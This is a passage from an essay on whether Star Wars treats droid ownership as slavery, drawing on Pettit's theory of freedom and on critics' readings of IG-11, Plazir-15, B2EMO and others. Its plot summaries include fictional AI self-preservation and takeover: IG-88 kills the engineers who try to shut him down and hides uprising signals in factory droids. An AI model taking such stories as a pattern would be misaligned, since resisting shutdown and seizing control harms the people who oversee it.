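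The difference shows when droids change hands. Bail Organa told Captain Antilles to treat R2-D2 and C-3PO well, but that instruction didn't bind the Jawas or Owen. A good owner can't make the next owner good, and he also has the power to choose who that is. C-3PO discovers this in Jabba's palace, when Luke offers him to Jabba as a gift in a recorded message. Pettit holds that people can be dominated without knowing it, and that someone who finds out later will see that his position was bad all along. The gift is a trick, but C-3PO still learns from it that his owner could have given him away at any time.

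The philosopher Niko Kolodny offers a rival account that is more lenient toward kind owners. He thinks the more serious wrong is subordination, or ranking below someone else in a hierarchy. As Pettit describes Kolodny's view, greater power subordinates someone only if the stronger party uses it or endorses the imbalance, or if the weaker party submits to it. An owner who never gave orders to a droid who never deferred to him might therefore do no wrong. But Luke does give orders, and C-3PO defers to nearly everyone, so very few owners in the saga would meet this standard.

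Kindness still matters, because a droid is far better off in Luke's garage than in Jabba's dungeon. Both wrong their droids by owning them, but Jabba also wrongs his by treating them cruelly.

### IG-11 and the farmer who would not be hired

*The Mandalorian* follows Din Djarin, a bounty hunter who can't stand droids. Flashbacks in the first season's finale show the Separatists' battle droids devastating his home world when he was a boy. In the opening episode he works briefly with IG-11, a droid bounty hunter who agrees to split the reward, insists on getting credit for the job and has no visible owner. When IG-11 tries to kill their target, a small alien child later named Grogu, Din shoots him in the head.

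A farmer named Kuiil finds the wreck of IG-11. According to Wookieepedia's *Chapter 7*, he claims it as flotsam under the New Republic's charter, takes it home and repairs it. IG-11 has to relearn everything, and Kuiil teaches him with "patience and affirmation" until he can serve tea. Kuiil says that droids are neither good nor bad and only reflect whoever imprints them. When Din needs someone to look after Grogu, Kuiil offers to reprogram IG-11 as a nurse. Din objects because he distrusts the droid, and neither of them asks what IG-11 thinks.

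Din first tried to hire Kuiil, who refused because he won't enter anyone's service again. Explicating Star Wars' *Kuiil* quotes him saying that he was "sold to the Empire" and that it took "the labor of three of your human lifetimes" to buy his freedom. He then joins Din without pay, to keep Grogu out of Imperial slavery, and dies protecting him. The essay calls him a free being who serves willingly. That seems right, since he had shown he was free by turning down the job. IG-11 gets no such chance to refuse, although Kuiil, who owns him, knows better than almost anyone what it is like to have an owner.

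Kuiil cannot easily defend himself with his theory that droids merely reflect their makers. The theory implies that IG-11 had no character of his own for Kuiil to override, but Kuiil also says that the droid developed a personality from its experiences, and a personality is more than a reflection. A better defence is that IG-11 had been a killer, and careful teaching was a mild way to make him safe. That would justify the teaching, but not claiming him as salvage.

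After Kuiil's death, IG-11 rescues Grogu and then finds Din badly wounded. Din's creed forbids any living thing to see his face, but *The Mandalorian Earns His Signet and So Much More in Chapter 8* (2019) notes that IG-11 isn't technically alive. IG-11 therefore takes off the helmet, treats the wound and makes a joke to put Din at ease.

Soon afterwards the group is stuck in a boat on an underground river of lava, with stormtroopers waiting at the exit. IG-11 carries an explosive charge, and his manufacturer's orders are to destroy himself if he faces capture. He asks Din to assure him that Grogu will be safe, so that he can follow that order. Din refuses and says they need him. IG-11 tells Din there is nothing to be sad about, since IG-11 was never alive, then wades through the lava and blows himself up among the troopers.

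Dork Side of the Force argues that IG-11 dies because he is fulfilling his purpose and cannot get around the self-destruct command, not because he chooses to die out of love for his friends. The dialogue only partly supports this. IG-11 agrees that protecting Grogu outranks the manufacturer's command, so the command alone can't explain what he does. Kuiil gave him the goal of protecting Grogu, but IG-11 himself works out that no plan will save both him and Grogu, and chooses the one that saves Grogu.

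IG-11 is free to refuse Din, who has no authority over him and fails to stop him. The series never shows whether IG-11 could have refused Kuiil, who could have reprogrammed him again at any time.

By then Din is grieving for a droid, which would have been unthinkable for him a few episodes earlier, but his affection gives IG-11 very little control over what happens next. In the third season Din has the remains switched back on, and IG-11 reverts to his old programming and goes after Grogu. Mechanics later turn the body into a walking vehicle for Grogu, called IG-12, which Looper's *The Mandalorian S3 Ch 23* considers disrespectful to IG-11's legacy. At the end of the season IG-11 himself is running again, as the marshal of a town. He may well like the job, but his friends had made his remains into a monument, tried and failed to repair him, and turned his body into a vehicle, all without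 any instructions from him.

### The willing workers of Plazir-15

In the episode "Guns for Hire" (2023), Din and Bo-Katan Kryze, a Mandalorian noblewoman, visit the planet Plazir-15. Its citizens devote themselves to the arts and politics while reprogrammed droids, many of them old battle droids, do the manual work. Some droids have started attacking people, and the rulers ask the visitors to find out why.

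Din kicks his way along a line of super battle droids at a dockyard until one hits back. He and Bo-Katan chase it through the city and destroy it. It was carrying a token from the Resistor, a droid bar where the music stops when the two humans walk in. Din threatens to rip out the bartender's memory circuit, and the bartender explains that the droids would never want to hurt organics. According to The A.V. Club, the droids like organics and are happy to do the work, because humans built them and live such short lives.

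This is the saga's clearest statement that droids want to serve, but the circumstances make it poor evidence. The droid bartender is speaking to Din, who is armed and has been kicking droids all day. The bartender also has a more urgent motive than gratitude. As TV Tropes' *The Mandalorian S3E6 Chapter 22* points out, the droids fear that if the attacks continue, human workers will replace them and most of them will be scrapped.

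The Resistor serves only one drink, nepenthé, a lubricant carrying microscopic particles that update the droids' instructions. The planet's security commissioner has contaminated a batch to make the drinkers violent. The bar is a refuge where droids can choose their company, but whoever controls the supply can change what they want while they relax.

The droids also depend on an election. The commissioner has a button that supposedly shuts down every droid on the planet, and the citizens have voted not to use it because they can't manage without the droids. The vote favored the droids, as a kind master's decisions usually favor his servants, but the citizens could vote next month to scrap them. Joseph Priestley made a similar point about Britain's lightly taxed American colonies. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argued that a parliament that could take one penny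 from the colonists could also take their last.

As far as the episode shows, the droids of Plazir-15 can choose how to spend an evening but can't refuse to work. The citizens, the commissioner, the supplier of the droids' drinks and an armed visitor could all overrule them.

Gizmodo's *The Mandalorian's Relationship With Droids Is Completely Messed Up* calls the episode "one of the most morally repugnant hours of Star Wars" and accuses it of approving of an exploited underclass. Looper considers it a drastic step forward because it shows sentient droids who have received a second chance and want to work without the threat of replacement. Both are partly right. The plot clears the droids and shows that Din was wrong to suspect them. But the bartender asked for very little, and at the end the droids return to the same jobs, still subject to the same button.

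Din's behaviour is a setback too, because his friendship with IG-11 did not stop him from mistreating other droids. Gizmodo notes that he began the season insisting that IG-11 was the only good droid in the galaxy, then constantly disparaged R5-D4, the astromech he got instead. TV Tropes judges him less harshly because the droids he kicks are the same model as the one that nearly killed him as a boy.

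### If the wish to serve is built in

Even if the bartender meant every word, one could object that a wish to serve can't justify the service if the people who benefit built the wish in. Douglas Adams gave an extreme example in *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), where a cow bred to want to be eaten comes to the table and recommends its own shoulder. The cow is delighted, but most readers share the hero's horror.

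Pettit's work gives a reason for this reaction. IEET's *Freedom* describes an argument against the idea that people are free as long as nothing frustrates their wishes. If that were true, a prisoner could free himself by learning to want whatever the warden wants. The droids' case looks worse than the prisoner's, because he changes his own mind, whereas the people of Plazir-15 had someone change their droids' minds.

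The reply is that every creature's wishes have causes, and nobody chooses to enjoy sugar or to love their children. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended creating robots who sincerely want to do our chores. He argues that such a robot has not lost some other life, because it would never have existed without that design, and that it may find laundry as satisfying as we find our own pursuits.

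The reply shows that a built-in wish can be a real wish. A droid who loves translating has as good a reason to do what he loves as anyone else, and it would be patronizing to stop him. But having wishes shaped by one's past is different from having someone control them now. Parents lose that control as a child grows up, and even K-2SO could argue with the rebels after they reprogrammed him. The droids of Plazir-15 are still under such control, because they receive new instructions with every drink.

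The reply also fails to justify ownership, because if droids really want to serve, their owners don't need to own them. The owners could take away the button, stop putting instructions in the drinks and let any droid leave who wanted to, and on the bartender's account hardly any would. An owner who keeps the power to stop his droid from leaving evidently isn't sure that the droid would stay, even if he says he is.

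The cow is a harder case, because an unlocked door would make no difference to it. Even a droid without a master might have a complaint against his maker if he was designed so that he could never want anything but service. The droids in the films are rarely like that; R2-D2, for example, wants many things, including some that go against his orders.

### B2EMO is asked what he wants

The best candidate for a droid whom nobody wrongs is B2EMO in *Andor*, an old, stammering salvage droid who lives on the planet Ferrix with Maarva, Cassian Andor's adoptive mother. When she dies in the eleventh episode (2022), her neighbours come to clear the house, and the scene opens from the droid's point of view. Brasso, a family friend who works in the salvage yard, tells him they are about to take her body out and offers to clear the room so he can say goodbye in private. B2EMO answers, "I d-don't want to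 be alone. I want Maarva," according to Lucasfilm's episode guide for *Daughter of Ferrix*.

Inverse's *Star Wars canon is fixing the most bigoted thing* points out that nobody suggests erasing the droid's memory or switching him off. In *Revenge of the Sith*, by contrast, a kind senator orders C-3PO's memory wiped in passing. The Escapist adds that Brasso finds the droid little jobs and takes time off work so that he is never left alone.

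B2EMO can refuse much of what people ask of him. Reactor describes how he closes down when he doesn't like what people tell him, and how he refuses to leave the house. Brasso is big enough to carry him out, but he offers to stay the night with him instead, and takes him in afterwards. B2EMO does have to leave in the end, but Brasso responds to his refusal by negotiating.

This seems more like looking after a child or a confused grandparent than like ownership. Critics of Pettit have cited such relationships against him, since parents have great power over their children and few people think family life is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a relationship can be good as a whole without every part of it being good. Laws that gave children rights against their parents improved families by limiting a power that children can't entirely escape. By the same reasoning, Brasso's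 care for B2EMO would be just as admirable if the law forbade him to sell the droid.

Nothing in the series indicates that such a law exists. Inverse calls B2EMO "a citizen of Ferrix", but he has no visible rights there. Social norms may protect him almost as well as rights would. Pettit allows that they can sometimes protect people where the law does not, if the prospect of disgrace is enough to restrain the powerful. Everyone on Ferrix knows B2EMO, the neighbours speak to him with respect, and Brasso would probably confront anyone who tried to sell him for parts. If that protection is reliable, B2EMO is freer than R2-D2, even though R2-D2 is braver and far more capable.

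In the second season (2025), B2EMO is hiding on a farming planet with Brasso, Cassian's friend Bix and a teenager named Wilmon. An Imperial inspection forces them to flee. Dork Side of the Force's *Andor season 2, episode 3 recap* mentions that Brasso leaves B2EMO in the care of his girlfriend, Talia. Wilmon then slips off to say goodbye to his own girlfriend, which puts the escape at risk, and Brasso goes to look for him. Cassian arrives in a stolen ship and gets Bix and Wilmon out, but Brasso is killed and B2EMO stays behind.

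SlashFilm's *You May Have Missed Andor Season 2's Most Heartbreaking Moment* calls leaving B2EMO behind a crime against droids and against friendship, partly in fun. It notes that he had been told the separation would last only a few days. Cassian has a reasonable excuse, since Imperial forces are closing in and a detour might have killed everyone. Brasso presumably meant what he said. Still, the adults decided where B2EMO would live, and he had to wait. SlashFilm reports that Tony Gilroy, the series' creator, based the droid's personality on "an older dog". People do leave dogs with friends in an emergency, but they would at least ask a grandfather before leaving him with someone.

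The finale briefly shows B2EMO again, and GamesRadar+'s *The most upsetting part of the Andor season 2 finale* presents it as a comfort that he has Bix and her baby for company. His life has gone about as well as a war allows because he happened to live among people who almost all loved him.

### Droids without owners

The obvious way to free a droid is to remove its owner, and in a few stories droids try this on a large scale. L3-37's revolt on Kessel succeeds for a few minutes. IG-88, one of the two droids among Darth Vader's bounty hunters in *The Empire Strikes Back*, has much bigger plans in Kevin J. Anderson's contribution to *Tales of the Bounty Hunters* (1996), now part of Legends. When the engineers who built him realize he is sentient, they try to shut him down. He kills everyone in the plant and escapes with three copies of himself, who automatically share his thoughts.

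IG-88 wants droids to rule the galaxy and organics to disappear. He takes over a world of droid factories and hides instructions in the droids it ships, so that they will rise up when he sends a signal. He loads himself into the computer of the second Death Star to send it, and amuses himself there by playing tricks on the Emperor. The rebels then blow up the station without knowing he is in it.

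IG-88's first killings have some excuse, since the engineers were about to end his life for having a mind. His revolution is harder to excuse, even leaving aside the extermination. The droids in it would not be rebelling in any ordinary sense, because IG-88 has already reprogrammed them to fight, and they don't know about it until the signal comes. He has used the same power over them that their owners have.

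*Dark Droids*, a 2023 Marvel comics event written by Charles Soule, separates rebellion from freedom more clearly, because its droids turn on their masters and end up less free than before. An artificial mind called the Scourge spreads from droid to droid and takes control of each one, though an organic watching from outside might think the droids had finally risen. Luke could order C-3PO about, but C-3PO could still complain, stall and hide. A droid controlled by the Scourge no longer has a self that could complain.

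The same comics include Ajax Sigma, a droid who leads a hidden community of droids without masters. Of all these examples, his community comes closest to freedom, but it has to hide. A runaway slave in a remote swamp may have nobody giving him orders, but he can't travel, trade or sleep soundly as long as the law would hand him back. To be free, Ajax Sigma's followers would also need to be able to disagree with him and leave, or he would just be another master.

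Pettit's test of whether people have enough security is whether they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He specifies "good reason" because some free people are timid and some slaves are defiant. By this test, a droid's freedom depends on what the people it talks to could do to it, not on how boldly it speaks. C-3PO would probably still call people "sir" if nobody could sell him, and L3-37 would mock her captain even if he could have her wiped.

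To pass the test, a droid would need his bolt removed, but he would also have to be able to turn down work and leave, and nobody could have the power to wipe or reprogram him at will. He would also need a way to pay for power and repairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who can't meet their basic needs often end up under the control of whoever can, and a free droid with a failing battery would be in that position within days.

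The law would also have to change, even under the New Republic, the government the heroes fought to establish. Kuiil, the gentlest owner in the saga, claimed IG-11 under its charter because he found him broken. By that rule, anyone who found a free droid after a serious breakdown could claim him, though no one can claim a wounded man by bandaging him.

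## Why the heroes' ownership of droids passes without blame

In *Attack of the Clones*, Anakin learns that Cliegg Lars, a moisture farmer on Tatooine, bought his mother from Watto, freed her and married her. Cliegg's son Owen later buys C-3PO and R2-D2 from the Jawas and doesn't think of freeing them. The films treat the first purchase as a rescue and the second as a routine errand. This contrast is described in the last two premises of the inconsistency argument, which hold that the saga condemns the enslavement of organics but shows its heroes owning droids without treating this as a wrong.

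### How the saga treats organic slaves

Most owners of organic slaves in the films are villains or rogues, and several of them suffer for it. Watto bets on the wrong racer and loses both Anakin and his money. In *Return of the Jedi*, Jabba keeps Leia chained beside his throne until she strangles him with the chain. When Padmé learns that Anakin is a slave, she starts to cite the Republic's laws against slavery, and Shmi replies that the Republic doesn't exist on Tatooine. Kamal adds the example of the Wookiees, whose enslavement by the Empire is considered a heinous crime in this galaxy.

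The heroes do surprisingly little about any of this. Qui-Gon Jinn, the Jedi who discovers Anakin, tells Shmi that he didn't come to free slaves. In a Washington Free Beacon essay, Last accuses him of gambling only for the slave he wanted. That is unfair, because Qui-Gon also tried to win Shmi, but Watto refused. It is harder to answer Emmet Asher-Perrin's complaint in *Feral Ewoks and Other Disturbing Things* that the Jedi never went back for her.

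One reader of that essay defended the Jedi as advisers to governments rather than policemen. The reader argued that slavery was legal on Tatooine and that the Jedi would achieve little by forcing their morality on the galaxy. That may excuse them from raiding the planet, but they could have legally bought one woman's freedom, as a farmer did.

Another reader thought the writers intended the neglect. In this reading, the Republic's complacency about slaves, clones and droids was a symptom of the decadence that let the Empire take over. The heroes' indifference would then be part of the story's moral. But the reader admitted that this would be easier to believe if the victorious rebels had done something for droids.

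The later films have the same gap. In *The Last Jedi*, the fleeing heroes Finn and Rose release a casino's racing animals but leave behind the ill-treated children who look after them. Alpaugh points out that L3-37's revolt on Kessel also frees the mine's organic slaves, so a droid helps free more organic slaves than any Jedi does in the films.

The fourth premise still holds, since a story can condemn something that its heroes fail to put right. But people who can leave Shmi in slavery for years are unlikely to worry about R2-D2, which makes the heroes' treatment of droids less surprising.

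### What characters accept and what a film endorses

Luke accepts droid ownership, but that doesn't show that the film presents it as acceptable. Looper's 2026 essay on droids also separates what people in the galaxy believe from what the franchise conveys to its audience.

Three questions help to tell whether a work criticizes the ownership it depicts. Does anyone sympathetic object? Does the owner suffer for owning someone? Does the framing give the audience a reason to doubt what the characters take for granted? A work can be critical without meeting all three tests. In *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes he will go to hell for helping Jim escape from slavery, and nobody he respects tells him otherwise. Readers know he is wrong because Mark Twain made Jim the kindest person in the book.

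| Who is owned | Does anyone sympathetic object? | Does the owner pay for it? | Does the framing invite doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anakin and Shmi, by Watto | Padmé does | He loses Anakin and his money | Yes |
| Leia, by Jabba | Her friends come to free her | She kills him | Yes |
| The droids on Kessel, by a crime syndicate | L3-37 does | The droids wreck the control room | Yes, while the revolt lasts |
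| R2-D2 and C-3PO, by Owen and then Luke | No | No | Hardly |

The table suggests that the saga's moral treatment of droid ownership depends partly on who the owner is, not only on the distinction between organics and droids. Viewers may object when the owner is a gangster, but they get no encouragement to object when he is Luke.

The film mourns Owen as an innocent man, although he bought droids. Stormtroopers trace them to his farm and kill him and his wife, but they would have done the same if he had hired the droids at a good wage, so his death is not a punishment for owning them. The troopers also kill the Jawas, who abducted and sold C-3PO. He helps to burn their bodies, and nothing in his manner suggests that he finds this strange. The film leaves viewers to judge the Jawas for themselves, as Last did when he watched the scene as a boy. He remembers thinking "Good riddance" without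 knowing why he hated them so much.

Cyrus Patell makes the best case that the films do judge owners. His *Notes on a Galaxy Far, Far Away* (2022) calls the droids an "ethical index" because the good characters treat their advanced droids as individuals who deserve respect and protection, while the bad ones treat theirs as interchangeable and disposable. Lucas's earlier film *THX 1138* had cold robot policemen, so the warmth of the droids in *Star Wars* was a deliberate change.

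The plot supports this well. At the start of the 1977 film, Imperial gunners let an escape pod go because it carries no life-forms. R2-D2 is aboard with the Death Star plans, and the Empire eventually loses the station because it doesn't take droids seriously.

But Patell's index measures how people treat the droids they have, so an owner can get the highest score. Luke is respectful and protective, yet he gives R2-D2 and C-3PO to Jabba in a recorded message. In the 1977 film, contempt for droids is a mistake with serious consequences, but owning them has no comparable consequences.

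### The peasants of *The Hidden Fortress*

One explanation for the missing blame is the droids' origin in Akira Kurosawa's *The Hidden Fortress* (1958), in which two quarrelling peasants, Tahei and Matashichi, get mixed up in a general's attempt to smuggle a princess and her clan's gold through enemy territory. Lucas discussed the film in a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Criterion Collection's *George Lucas on Akira Kurosawa*. He was intrigued that "the story was told from the two lowest characters", as quoted in SlashFilm's *‘Star Wars’ Owes a Great Debt to Akira Kurosawa’s ‘The Hidden Fortress’*. The University of Illinois Library's *Early Scenes with Luke* dates the idea of using the droids' point of view to his January 1975 plot summary.

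The two films are closely parallel at first. According to BFI's *How Star Wars conquered cinema with help from The Hidden Fortress*, each pair separates within ten minutes and reunites in captivity, and both are "sold into bondage". That phrase fits the peasants only loosely, because nobody buys them. Soldiers make them dig for the gold with other prisoners, and they escape in an uprising.

Lucas made another, more important change when he divided the peasants' part between Han Solo and the droids. The general keeps the peasants with him by promising them a share of the gold, and the Criterion Collection's *The Hidden Fortress* quotes him saying that he can rely on their greed. BFI observes that Lucas gave this motive to Han, whom the heroes promise to make rich, while the droids help out of loyalty to their masters.

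In Kurosawa's film, the princess meets a young woman from her own defeated clan at an inn, learns that she has been sold, and insists that the general buy her freedom. Lucas kept a princess, a general and two lowly companions, but no one in *Star Wars* objects when the droids are sold.

The influence explains why the droids bicker, complain without expecting anyone to listen, and open the film. It also helps explain why viewers stop thinking about the sale so soon. Forces of Geek (2014) observes that the droids carry the 1977 film only until Luke appears and becomes its focus. The audience follows R2-D2 through his capture in the desert. By the evening, it is watching Luke stare at two suns and long to leave home, and its sympathy has moved to him, though his uncle has just bought the droid.

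Even this arrangement was partly an accident of editing. While Lucas was writing the third draft, his friends Matt Robbins and Hal Barwood told him that audiences needed to meet Luke earlier, so he added scenes that he later cut. If they had stayed in, viewers would have been on Luke's side before the Jawas arrived.

### Guiltless killing and sympathy on demand

Another explanation is that the heroes need enemies they can kill without guilt, and Pop Culture Detective argues that the prequels' battle droids exist for this purpose. If audiences started to think of droids as people, the killing in these battles would no longer seem guiltless.

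The droid armies explain the acceptance of droid ownership better in the prequels than in the original film. The enemies in the 1977 film were human, and Luke killed many of them when he blew up the Death Star. Audiences had already learned from the films to accept droid ownership more than twenty years before the first battle droid appeared. At most, the droid armies gave later writers a reason not to change how the films treated it.

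Pop Culture Detective argues more broadly that the stories switch sympathy for droids on and off, treating a droid as a friend in scenes that need one and as equipment in the others. The video's best example is IG-11's death in *The Mandalorian*. The scene is moving because Din and the audience think IG-11 is alive, while IG-11 says he never was.

A reader of *Feral Ewoks* recalls a similar case in the novel *The New Rebellion*, in which a villain hides bombs in droids and the droids huddle together to shield others from the explosion. The reader was disturbed that the story showed droids behaving so well but left their treatment unchanged.

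Switching describes the pattern but doesn't explain why audiences accept it. Plenty of people cry over a film about a talking pig and eat bacon the next morning without feeling hypocritical. They would rather not connect the two. A Hypable article makes a similar point about *Solo*. If L3-37 is right, the complacency of the people around her is appalling, and R2-D2, C-3PO and BB-8 may be slaves, which the writer calls "not something we want to think of as a fandom". Viewers have a reason to prefer the films' account of droid service, because it lets them keep loving both R2-D2 and Luke.

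### Did anyone think about it?

The simplest explanation is that the makers of Star Wars never considered what droid ownership implied. Kamal thinks Lucas almost certainly didn't plan to make droids the slaves of the galaxy. On this account, Lucas wanted funny robots, and robots in such a world would have owners.

Historical distance is not much of an excuse. Goldberg's column, as reprinted in The Patriot Post, says that when his daughter asks about *I Love Lucy* and why girls were expected to stay at home, he explains that people saw things differently then. But people in 1977 did not see slavery differently from how people see it now. The television series *Roots*, about an African captive and his descendants in America, had drawn an enormous American audience that January, four months before *Star Wars* opened. Last compares the Jawas' capture of R2-D2 to the capture of Kunta Kinte in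 *Roots*. Millions of Americans must have seen both within months, but few seem to have made the connection, and the film's makers were no more oblivious than their audience.

Lucas has since claimed that one part of the droids' treatment was intentional. *George Lucas hits back at Star Wars diversity criticism* (Perry, 2024) reports his response, at the Cannes film festival on 24 May 2024, to criticism that his six films were too white and too male. He said that most of the characters were aliens and that the idea was to accept people whether they were furry or green. He said the discrimination in the films was against robots, as a way of saying that "people are always discriminating against something". He added that such discrimination was already starting with AI, which people say they can't trust.

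Looper's *George Lucas Fired Back At Critics* takes this as proof of a deliberate comment on prejudice, and Fox News also reports it as part of his commentary. There is reason to believe him about the cantina. The bartender's rule affects the plot only by sending the droids outside, so somebody must have wanted it for its own sake. Daring Fireball's *‘We Don’t Serve Their Kind Here’* (2026) counts it among the small touches that Lucas got right. Before this scene, every character whose face the audience has seen is human. Luke then walks into a room full of aliens, and even there droids are turned away.

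The remark is still weak evidence of a general plan. Lucas made it 47 years after the film, while defending himself against a different complaint. It also doesn't describe the films very accurately, because aliens face discrimination too. Asher-Perrin points out that the Empire's forces are entirely human and that the Gungans of Naboo have no senator until the human queen needs their army.

Lucas was talking about prejudice, specifically discrimination and distrust, and none of these reports quotes him on buying, selling or restraining droids. A person can own droids without being prejudiced against them. Someone who accepted the lesson of the cantina scene would let C-3PO in, but could still own him. Luke owns R2-D2 and trusts him with his life, just as a ship's crew may be fond of a slave who cooks for them.

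The claim is also hard to reconcile with Lucas's statements, from the time of the prequels, that droids have no soul. If they feel nothing, turning them away from a bar does them no wrong. Yet in a 1977 documentary that Pop Culture Detective quotes, he said he had set out to take two robots and "make them into human beings". He needed C-3PO to be someone when he told the story, but he could describe C-3PO as a machine when he explained his world. Perhaps the plots never required him to reconcile the two views.

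The makers of Star Wars probably thought about droids as outsiders long before they thought about them as property. By 1999, when *The Phantom Menace* included a joke about selling C-3PO, they could no longer plausibly have overlooked droid ownership.

### Slavery as atmosphere

The Pop Culture Detective video makes the fullest version of the complaint and treats droids as part of a long tradition. Since *R.U.R.*, writers have used robots to represent people whom others regarded as disposable labour, so stories about artificial beings are seldom about the legal position of future machines. The video quotes Isiah Lavender III, a scholar of race in science fiction, who argues that Asimov's Three Laws protect humans by guaranteeing "the technological bondage and inferiority of robots". The video also contrasts *Star Wars* with the *Star Trek* episode "The Measure of a Man", in which a court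 must decide whether the android Data may refuse an order to let a scientist take him apart.

The video argues that *Star Wars* uses the same material without making much of a point. The auction, the bolts and the segregated bar make the galaxy feel rough and lived-in. Because the slaves are machines, the writers can draw this texture from the history of slavery without addressing that history. Taking race out turns slavery into a fantasy that audiences can enjoy comfortably. The video insists that this happens whatever the writers intended, since a story can't include slavery without evoking its racist past.

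Goldberg argues that Americans miss the slavery in *Star Wars* because they think of slavery as American. Romans praised loyal slaves for centuries. The Ottoman Empire used slaves as soldiers and officials, and one of them, Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, effectively ran the empire for fifteen years. A trusted droid with an important job and no freedom is more like Sokollu than like a field hand in Mississippi. A writer could draw on Ottoman or Roman slavery without saying anything about race in America.

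But Lucas drew on American history as well as Rome. The bartender's refusal to serve the droids had force in 1977 because it recalled segregated lunch counters, and Patell, who admires the film, agrees that it evoked the civil rights movement. The charge holds for this scene, because the film gives the indignity of segregation to two machines in a cast where hardly anyone is black. The charge is weaker for the sale on Tatooine, which could have taken place in many slave societies.

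The video points to artists who have successfully compared enslaved Africans with manufactured servants. It offers them as an answer to the possible objection that leaving race out was tactful, because a close comparison might insult the people it was meant to honour. The American singer Janelle Monáe, who is black, built *Metropolis* and *The ArchAndroid* around an android fugitive. Her "Many Moons" video takes place at an auction where wealthy bidders compete for androids. The situation is basically the same as in the Jawas' line-up, but viewers can't mistake the auction for ordinary shopping.

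The video also warns against stories in which the oppressed want to rule rather than to be free. It proposes that the rebels in *Star Wars* instead take up the droids' cause, and that droids across the galaxy join them as equal partners. Viewers already love the droids, so the writers wouldn't have to build sympathy for them.

*Solo* might have started this. On 31 May 2018, The Washington Post published a review whose headline said the film got one thing right, that droids "are basically slaves". Utrecht University lists the review among its popular publications, so an academic had helped bring the charge to a major newspaper within a week of the film's American release. The Los Angeles Review of Books was more critical, saying that no *Star Wars* film had done more to raise the questions about droids or less to answer them.

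### Are the rebels slaveholders?

The critic Sonny Bunch had defended the Empire's destruction of the planet Alderaan before Last used droids to argue half-seriously for the Empire. Droids gave this running joke its most uncomfortable material, because the films show the heroes owning them.

Last builds a case against the rebels from their use of droids. Their main fighter, the X-wing, needs a droid in the back as well as a human pilot, whereas the Empire's TIE fighters carry no droid. A medical droid treats Luke on the ice planet Hoth, and another gives him a new hand. Droids hurry about in the background of nearly every rebel base. On the Imperial side, Last found only one droid with a mind in the whole original trilogy, a protocol droid walking through the Death Star. Darth Vader also recruits the droid bounty hunters IG-88 and 4-LOM on the same terms as the organic ones.

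The count is a little too favourable to the Empire. When stormtroopers find C-3PO and R2-D2 in a Death Star control room, C-3PO asks to take R2-D2 to maintenance and they let him, evidently assuming that the station has its own droids. The two bounty hunters are weak evidence too, because a slaveholding state can hire free foreigners. Last's claim that the films contain no Imperial slavery was defensible in 2015, but *Solo* has since shown that the Empire enslaved Wookiees.

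The part about the rebels is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the joke. In *What to the Droid Is Life Day?*, the historian Edward Guimont (2019) writes that the rebels fought for a freedom "predicated on the automation of labor". This is no more shameful than an army using washing machines if droids are appliances, but if R2-D2 is a person, the rebels resemble the American revolutionaries, who declared all men equal and kept slaves. Goldberg considers this hypocrisy the only unique thing about American slavery.

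Last has shown that the rebels' cause is incomplete, but the resemblance doesn't make the Empire's cause just. In 1775 the British governor of Virginia offered freedom to slaves who left rebel masters and fought for the Crown. He had military reasons, but many slaves took the offer, and it gave them a real reason to support his side. The Empire never makes droids such an offer.

### The fairy-tale defence

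Many viewers will feel that the ethics of owning droids is beside the point because *Star Wars* is a fairy tale. Fairy tales need servants, and audiences accept them without asking about their pay or wishes, as they do with Cinderella's coachman. The best support for this defence comes from George Lucas, although he was explaining why adults hated the prequels, not why heroes own droids. Marszal (2024), in *George Lucas on 'Star Wars' critics, diversity, and sneaking into Cannes*, quotes him telling the festival audience that *Star Wars* is for twelve-year-olds: "It's a kid's movie. It's always been a kid's movie."

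The defence has some force. Every story leaves most of its world unexamined, and a film that stopped to justify every household arrangement, such as those on Owen's farm, would be unbearable. For a single adventure film from 1977 whose two main droids are comic characters, the defence is probably a sufficient answer to anyone who thinks the film is wicked.

The fairy-tale defense works less well for a saga that keeps bringing up slavery. C-3PO begs Luke not to deactivate him, while Cinderella's coachman makes no such plea to the fairy godmother. Cinderella herself is an unpaid servant, and her escape is the happy ending. In Disney's *Beauty and the Beast* (1991), another fairy tale, the talking clock and candlestick are household staff under a spell who long to be human again. The film grants their wish, and children follow this without difficulty.

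In *Review of The History and Politics of Star Wars*, Nardi (2024) says decades of scholarship have shown Lucas commenting on controversies from the Vietnam War to the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law of 2001. Lucasfilm also cooperated on a collection of historians' essays that, according to Library Journal's *Star Wars and History*, covers how dictators come to power and the horrors of slavery. Since Lucasfilm invited historians to take the slavery in its films seriously, it can hardly object when viewers take the droids' servitude seriously too.

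Children are quick to notice unfairness. Last began hating the Jawas as a boy, and the Daring Fireball writer still remembers the cantina scene from about kindergarten age. But if a film can teach children that a bartender is wrong to turn droids away, it can also teach them that there is nothing wrong with buying one.

In any case, the defence doesn't dispute the fifth premise, that the films let the heroes own droids without blame. It is only an argument that this inconsistency doesn't matter in a story of this kind.

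### The story that Looper wants

Looper's 2026 essay is also partly a joke, and it ends by telling the galaxy's droids that they have nothing to lose but their restraining bolts. But it seriously calls for at least one proper story about the subjection of droids after 49 years. It argues that stories in which a character like Din gets over his dislike of droids are not enough, because they improve the owner and leave the droids' position unchanged. Even the best-loved droids, such as R2-D2 and B2EMO, have owners.

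The essay also cautions against using villains to speak for droids. The Scourge in *Dark Droids* draws attention to their servitude, but he is a maniac, so what he says is easy to dismiss. The essay mentions M4-78, a droid planet that the makers of a 2004 video game planned and then cut. Looper instead suggests a colony of independent droids, a mechanic who repairs obsolete models and helps them go free, or a motion for droid rights in the New Republic's Senate. The essay doesn't call for every story to pause for a speech.

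Kamal doubts that Disney, which owns Lucasfilm, would risk the subject. The risk is artistic as well as commercial. A good liberation story would change how viewers see the old films, much as *Revenge of the Sith* changed how they see C-3PO's first meeting with Luke. The saga would now be treating Luke's ease with his droids as a blind spot, and some viewers would resent losing an uncomplicated hero. The Senate motion would be the hardest of Looper's suggestions to write honestly, because Leia would have to decide how to vote with C-3PO standing behind her.
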